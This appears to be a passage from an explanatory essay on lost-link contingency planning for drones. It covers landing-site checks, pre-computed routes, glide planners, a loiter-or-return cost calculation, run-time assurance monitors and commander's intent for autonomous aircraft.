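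3. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it finds a safe place and makes an emergency landing.
4. If it can't keep flying or land safely, it stops the engines and opens a parachute.

When the link drops, the drone can't detect whether the loss is temporary or permanent, so in practice it has to switch from the first rule to the second after a timeout.

To follow the third rule, the drone needs its own camera as well as a stored table, so that it can find a landing place away from roads. A drone falling from 120 meters would hit the ground with about 8,200 joules, a third of the Airspeeder's energy at Goodwood. A parachute greatly reduces the danger to anyone underneath, but a drone that drifts onto a busy road can still cause a crash that kills several people, which Guerin and colleagues rate as the worst outcome.

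A neural network labels each pixel of the camera image as road, car, tree and so on. Such networks can be confidently wrong. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks were more than 99.6 percent certain that pictures of static or wavy lines showed animals or objects. Guerin and colleagues therefore added a second program that checks each proposed landing area. It runs the network ten times, each time with a random half of the units in some layers switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. A pixel counts as safe only if

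μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

where μ is the average "road" score and σ its standard deviation. A pixel with an average of 0.05 and a deviation of 0.02 passes, at 0.11. With a deviation of 0.03 it fails, at 0.14, although the average is the same. If the area fails, the drone tries another one or, if there is no time, ends the flight.

Checking a small area took just under five seconds on a workstation graphics processor, and a full image took more than a minute. Guerin and colleagues showed results for only two images. On one, taken at sunset, the network missed much of the road. The checking program flagged large parts of the missed road, but both missed many other stretches.

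One reason may be that the checker uses the same network, so a road that the network never learned to recognize can look safe ten times in a row. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, describes the equivalent problem in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault common to every identical copy and the established defense is to use different designs. Guerin and colleagues suggest adding public map data, which would be a different kind of evidence. But the drone makes an emergency landing when it has lost its position, so it can't tell where it is on the map.

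### Routes that a computer writes before take-off

Software can take over much of the planning without giving the aircraft any discretion. *High Performance System with Explicit Incorporation of ATC Regulations* (Kwan, 2018), a US patent application, describes a program that writes the lost-link plan on a laptop before the flight. The program uses databases of airports, radio towers, airspace, aircraft performance and places to crash to prepare pieces of route in advance, such as a path from a point with good radio reception to an airport. When the crew enters a mission, it joins these pieces into a complete plan. The aircraft follows that plan if the link is lost for a preset number of minutes.

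Kwan says the planning takes less than five minutes, compared with hours by hand for a long flight. He also calls the plans "error free," but the application gives no test results. The program uses the weather and the radio equipment's maintenance history to estimate the risk of losing the link, and the crew can change or cancel the mission if that risk is high. It also checks for conflicts with the lost-link plans of other drones in the area. That matters because a single jammer or failed satellite could put several aircraft on their contingency routes at once.

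A program that needs five minutes to write a lost-link plan could write a new one at each stage of the flight, which might have corrected the outdated lost-link altitude at Nogales. But the program relies on databases, and if a new housing estate is missing from the list of populated areas, every route that uses the list will be wrong. A human planner who overlooks the estate usually gets only one route wrong.

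### Planning a landing in flight

In Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, the aircraft has lost its engine, and the control link plays no part in the problem. A simulated Cessna 182 near Washington, D.C., has to glide to one of six airfields without flying through busy airspace or, where possible, over crowded neighborhoods. The planner first scores each airfield from 0 to 1 on five points and adds up the weighted scores:

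| What the planner scores | Weight |
|---|---|
| Height to spare for the glide | 0.50 |
| No airline traffic | 0.15 |
| Not a military field | 0.15 |
| Headwind on the runway | 0.10 |
| Length and width of the runway | 0.05 |

An airline airport with the best scores for glide, wind and runway gets 0.80, because it loses points only for airline traffic. A small civil field with the same wind score and a runway score of 0.4 gets 0.42 plus half its glide score, so it ranks higher if its glide score is above 0.76. The planner therefore gives up as much as a quarter of the glide margin to avoid airline traffic.

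The planner then searches for a path. It divides the sky into cells, estimates the traffic in each from recorded flights, and adds up the time the glide would spend in busy cells, helicopter routes and no-fly zones. It also factors in the number of people below, but Tekaslan and Atkins explain that the air-traffic total is usually so much larger that population affects the path only where the traffic risk is negligible. A city government might want the opposite priority, and it would have to read the equations closely to find out which one the planner uses.

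With only air traffic to account for, the planner took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop. A search that guarantees the best path took minutes, which is too long for a gliding aircraft.

This would have been useful at Nogales, where the gliding aircraft would have lost only about 30 feet of altitude during three seconds of computing. However, the planner assumes a known, steady wind and at least one runway within gliding distance, and the Predator B could not land by itself. The planner has two modes. In one, a pilot or ground operator picks between two candidate paths. In the other, the only one that would work without a link, the aircraft takes the path with the lower risk.

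An aircraft that has lost its link but still has a working engine can also wait. Glide planners don't need to include this option, so a lost-link planner would have to add it.

### Loiter or return

A planner needs a score for each outcome to compare waiting with leaving. *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (2023) covers air taxis and similar aircraft. In its framework, designers set a penalty for every action except continuing, and an extra penalty for landing immediately. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024) describes software that learns in simulated flights when to continue, turn back or divert. In both, the numbers designers choose largely determine how readily the aircraft abandons its mission.

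Suppose a drone is above a dam when its link fails. The job needs one more photograph, which takes a few seconds, but the pilot has to aim the camera. The battery will last another 40 minutes, the flight home takes 25, and the operator wants five minutes in reserve at landing. The drone can therefore loiter for ten minutes at most.

| Choice and outcome | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return at once | $600 | A second flight |
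| Loiter, and the link returns in time | $100 | The wait |
| Loiter, and the link stays down | $1,000 | The wait, a second flight, and $300 for the added risk on the way home |

The $300 stands for an extra 1 percent chance of losing a $30,000 drone because it starts home with less battery. If p is the probability that the link returns within ten minutes, the expected cost of loitering is

100p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 − 900p

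This equals the $600 cost of returning when p is 4/9, or about 44 percent. The drone should loiter if p is higher and return if it is lower.

The threshold depends heavily on the costs. If the route home crosses a town, where a crash might do $300,000 of damage, the expected cost of the added risk rises from $300 to $3,000. Loitering without regaining the link then costs $3,700, and the drone should wait only if the link has at least an 86 percent chance of returning.

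The best response also depends on how long the drone's fuel lets it wait. Suppose outages of this kind end at random, after 15 minutes on average. The chance that one ends within the ten minutes available is 49 percent, so with the original costs the drone should loiter. If the link had failed six minutes later, the drone could have waited only four minutes. The chance would have been 23 percent, and the drone should have left at once. A fixed instruction to loiter until the fuel limit would wrongly keep it waiting even in the second case.

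Estimating p is hard. Operators rarely publish how long their outages last, and the cause of an outage matters more to the estimate than the average length. If the signal faded as the drone flew behind a ridge on its stored map, p is close to zero. A strong signal that stops suddenly is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a crashed console or a jammer.

### A simple monitor over a complex planner

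An operator may not want to risk a battery on software that guesses at p. Run-time assurance limits the damage from a bad guess by letting a simple program override the complex one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which can be anything from a neural network to a human pilot, flies the aircraft. When a monitor detects that the aircraft is close to a safety limit, a switch hands control to a backup controller that does something simple and safe. Engineers concentrate their checking on the monitor, the switch and the backup because the primary controller may be too complicated to verify.

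For the drone at the dam, the monitor could be a single rule that sends the drone home when its remaining battery time is no more than the flight time home plus five minutes. The monitor would turn the drone around with 30 minutes of battery left even if the planner's estimate of p were 99 percent. An engineer can test this rule thoroughly in an afternoon, which isn't possible for the planner.

The limit must leave enough margin for the backup to work. In a headwind the flight home might take twice as long, so the monitor needs a wind estimate and a way to check that estimate. Each addition makes the monitor slightly more complex.

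In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to verify the backup controller in advance by checking the controllers' commands during operation. They proved that this arrangement is safe, and in one test neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A lost-link planner could work similarly. The aircraft would accept a new route only if a checker confirmed that the route cleared the terrain and the aircraft had enough fuel to fly it. Otherwise, it would keep the route the crew had stored.

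The monitor also has to be able to act by itself. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes a NASA project in which the monitor alerts the operator, who returns the aircraft to a safe state. During a lost link, nobody would receive the alert. The design in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) suits a lost link better because its monitor can start a contingency procedure or failsafe directly.

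A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers specified. The DesCert rule that sends a drone home after three lost links would stop a planner from flying back and forth at the edge of radio range. A monitor that measured only the fuel level would not have detected a problem at Nogales, because the tanks were far from empty when the engine stopped.

### Orders for an aircraft that cannot ask

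Armies have long had to give orders to people who may lose touch with headquarters. The US Army uses commander's intent, a statement of the result the commander wants and the key tasks that lead to it. A unit that is cut off can then abandon a plan that no longer works and still serve its purpose. Corbett (2025), in *Commander’s Intent for Machines*, proposes a version for drones. In his example, jamming isolates a small reconnaissance drone soon after launch, and it falls back on tasks stored before the flight:

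1. It flies to a series of search areas in a set order.
2. It scans its video for listed enemy equipment, navigating without satellites if necessary.
3. It calculates the coordinates of anything that matches.
4. It flies back toward the place where it lost the link, then toward its operator, until it can report.

Most of the mission takes place after the link has failed, and the aircraft then flies back to deliver the result. A stored meeting point some distance from the crew would keep the return flight from revealing their position.

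People choose the areas, their order and the objects to look for, and the drone mainly judges whether something matches, so it has less discretion than the term "intent" suggests. Corbett, an Army officer, prefers such specific tasks partly because they keep people involved in decisions about force. He adds that the necessary technologies exist but that no single military drone combines them.

The drone also needs a rule for a link that comes back briefly. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that an autonomous weapon should lose permissions immediately when its evidence gets worse and regain them slowly. Otherwise an enemy could influence when the weapon may act by using short bursts of interference, which are cheaper and harder to locate than constant jamming. The same idea works for navigation. The drone at the dam could wait for, say, 30 seconds of unbroken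 heartbeats before resuming its job. Oktenli also wants the system to lose only the permissions that the missing evidence supported, so a drone that may no longer attack could still navigate, observe and fly home.

Collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters, already take broad orders. An F-22 pilot gave one "high-level directives" in flight, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The broader the order, the more the aircraft has to work out for itself if the link fails. But only a human may decide to release a weapon, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, so an aircraft that loses its link before receiving that decision has to hold its fire.

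### Fixed response or discretion

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into two abilities: predicting what it will do, and correcting it when it does something else. When the link is lost, the operator can no longer correct the aircraft, so control depends entirely on prediction. This is probably the best argument for a fixed response, because anyone can read a table of contingency waypoints and work out where the aircraft will go. Controllers need this information to move other traffic.

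A planner is much harder to predict because it is meant to respond to situations that nobody listed. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the better rate, a planner with 100,000 lines would still contain 10 to 50 errors. Some would appear only in conditions that the testers hadn't thought of. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22s whose computers shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, a failure that testing had not revealed. Every aircraft of the same type would share the planner's errors, so one jammer could trigger the same error in all of them.

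The argument for letting aircraft choose their own response is that a predictable response can still be the wrong one. When the wind shifted in the FAA's Oakland simulation, everyone knew that the lost-link aircraft would land against the traffic, but nobody could stop it. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, gives a military example from D-Day, when the Allied airdrop scattered paratroopers across Normandy and ruined their detailed plans. Small groups who knew the general aim were still very hard for the Germans to counter. He acknowledges the drawback that nobody can necessarily predict the specific actions of a force working this way.

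Whether a machine can take the paratroopers' place depends on how well it understands the aim. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, says AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent." As a general statement, that is probably out of date, since current language models handle loosely worded instructions well. But a small drone may not have the computing power to run a large model, and a model that usually understands orders can still misread one. Without a link, the crew can't ask the drone to state its plan and then correct it. In C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, described commanding by intent as "a management of trust." An officer builds that trust over months of training with the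 same people. The nearest equivalent for a drone is a long record of test flights, which a software update can make much less useful.

The dam example gives a rough estimate of how much money discretion saves. Suppose that half of the drone's outages have an 80 percent chance of ending within ten minutes, and the other half have a 10 percent chance. With the original costs, always loitering costs an average of $595 per outage, and always returning costs $600. If the planner can distinguish the two kinds and loiters only in the first, the average falls to $440. If it misclassifies one outage in four, the average is about $519, which is still $76 less than always loitering, the cheaper fixed rule. Near an airport, a controller has to keep both the loiter area and the route home clear until the drone chooses. That extra work could easily cost more than $76 per outage, though it would cost almost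 nothing over empty desert.

The choice is less stark when the link is weak rather than lost. In *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future* (War on the Rocks), Scharre argues that control depends on the combination of onboard autonomy and the remaining connection. His example is a 12-kilobyte image from an F-15 strike, which is grainy but shows individual vehicles. Sending it takes about 1.7 seconds at 56 kilobits per second, the speed of a 1990s modem. Scharre gives a rate of two images per second, which seems to confuse bits with bytes. A connection too poor for steering could still send an operator a picture and relay the operator's choice between two routes.

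An aircraft that cannot reach its pilot may still be able to send its plan to controllers. Tekaslan and Atkins suggest sending the landing plan by data link to controllers and nearby aircraft. A lost-link aircraft would have to use a separate radio from the one that failed, and its planner would have to keep to its first choice unless a monitor overruled it. The controller would have as much warning as with a route stored before take-off if the route appeared on the controller's screen within the two minutes that the FAA's researchers recommended and the aircraft then waited four more minutes before turning.
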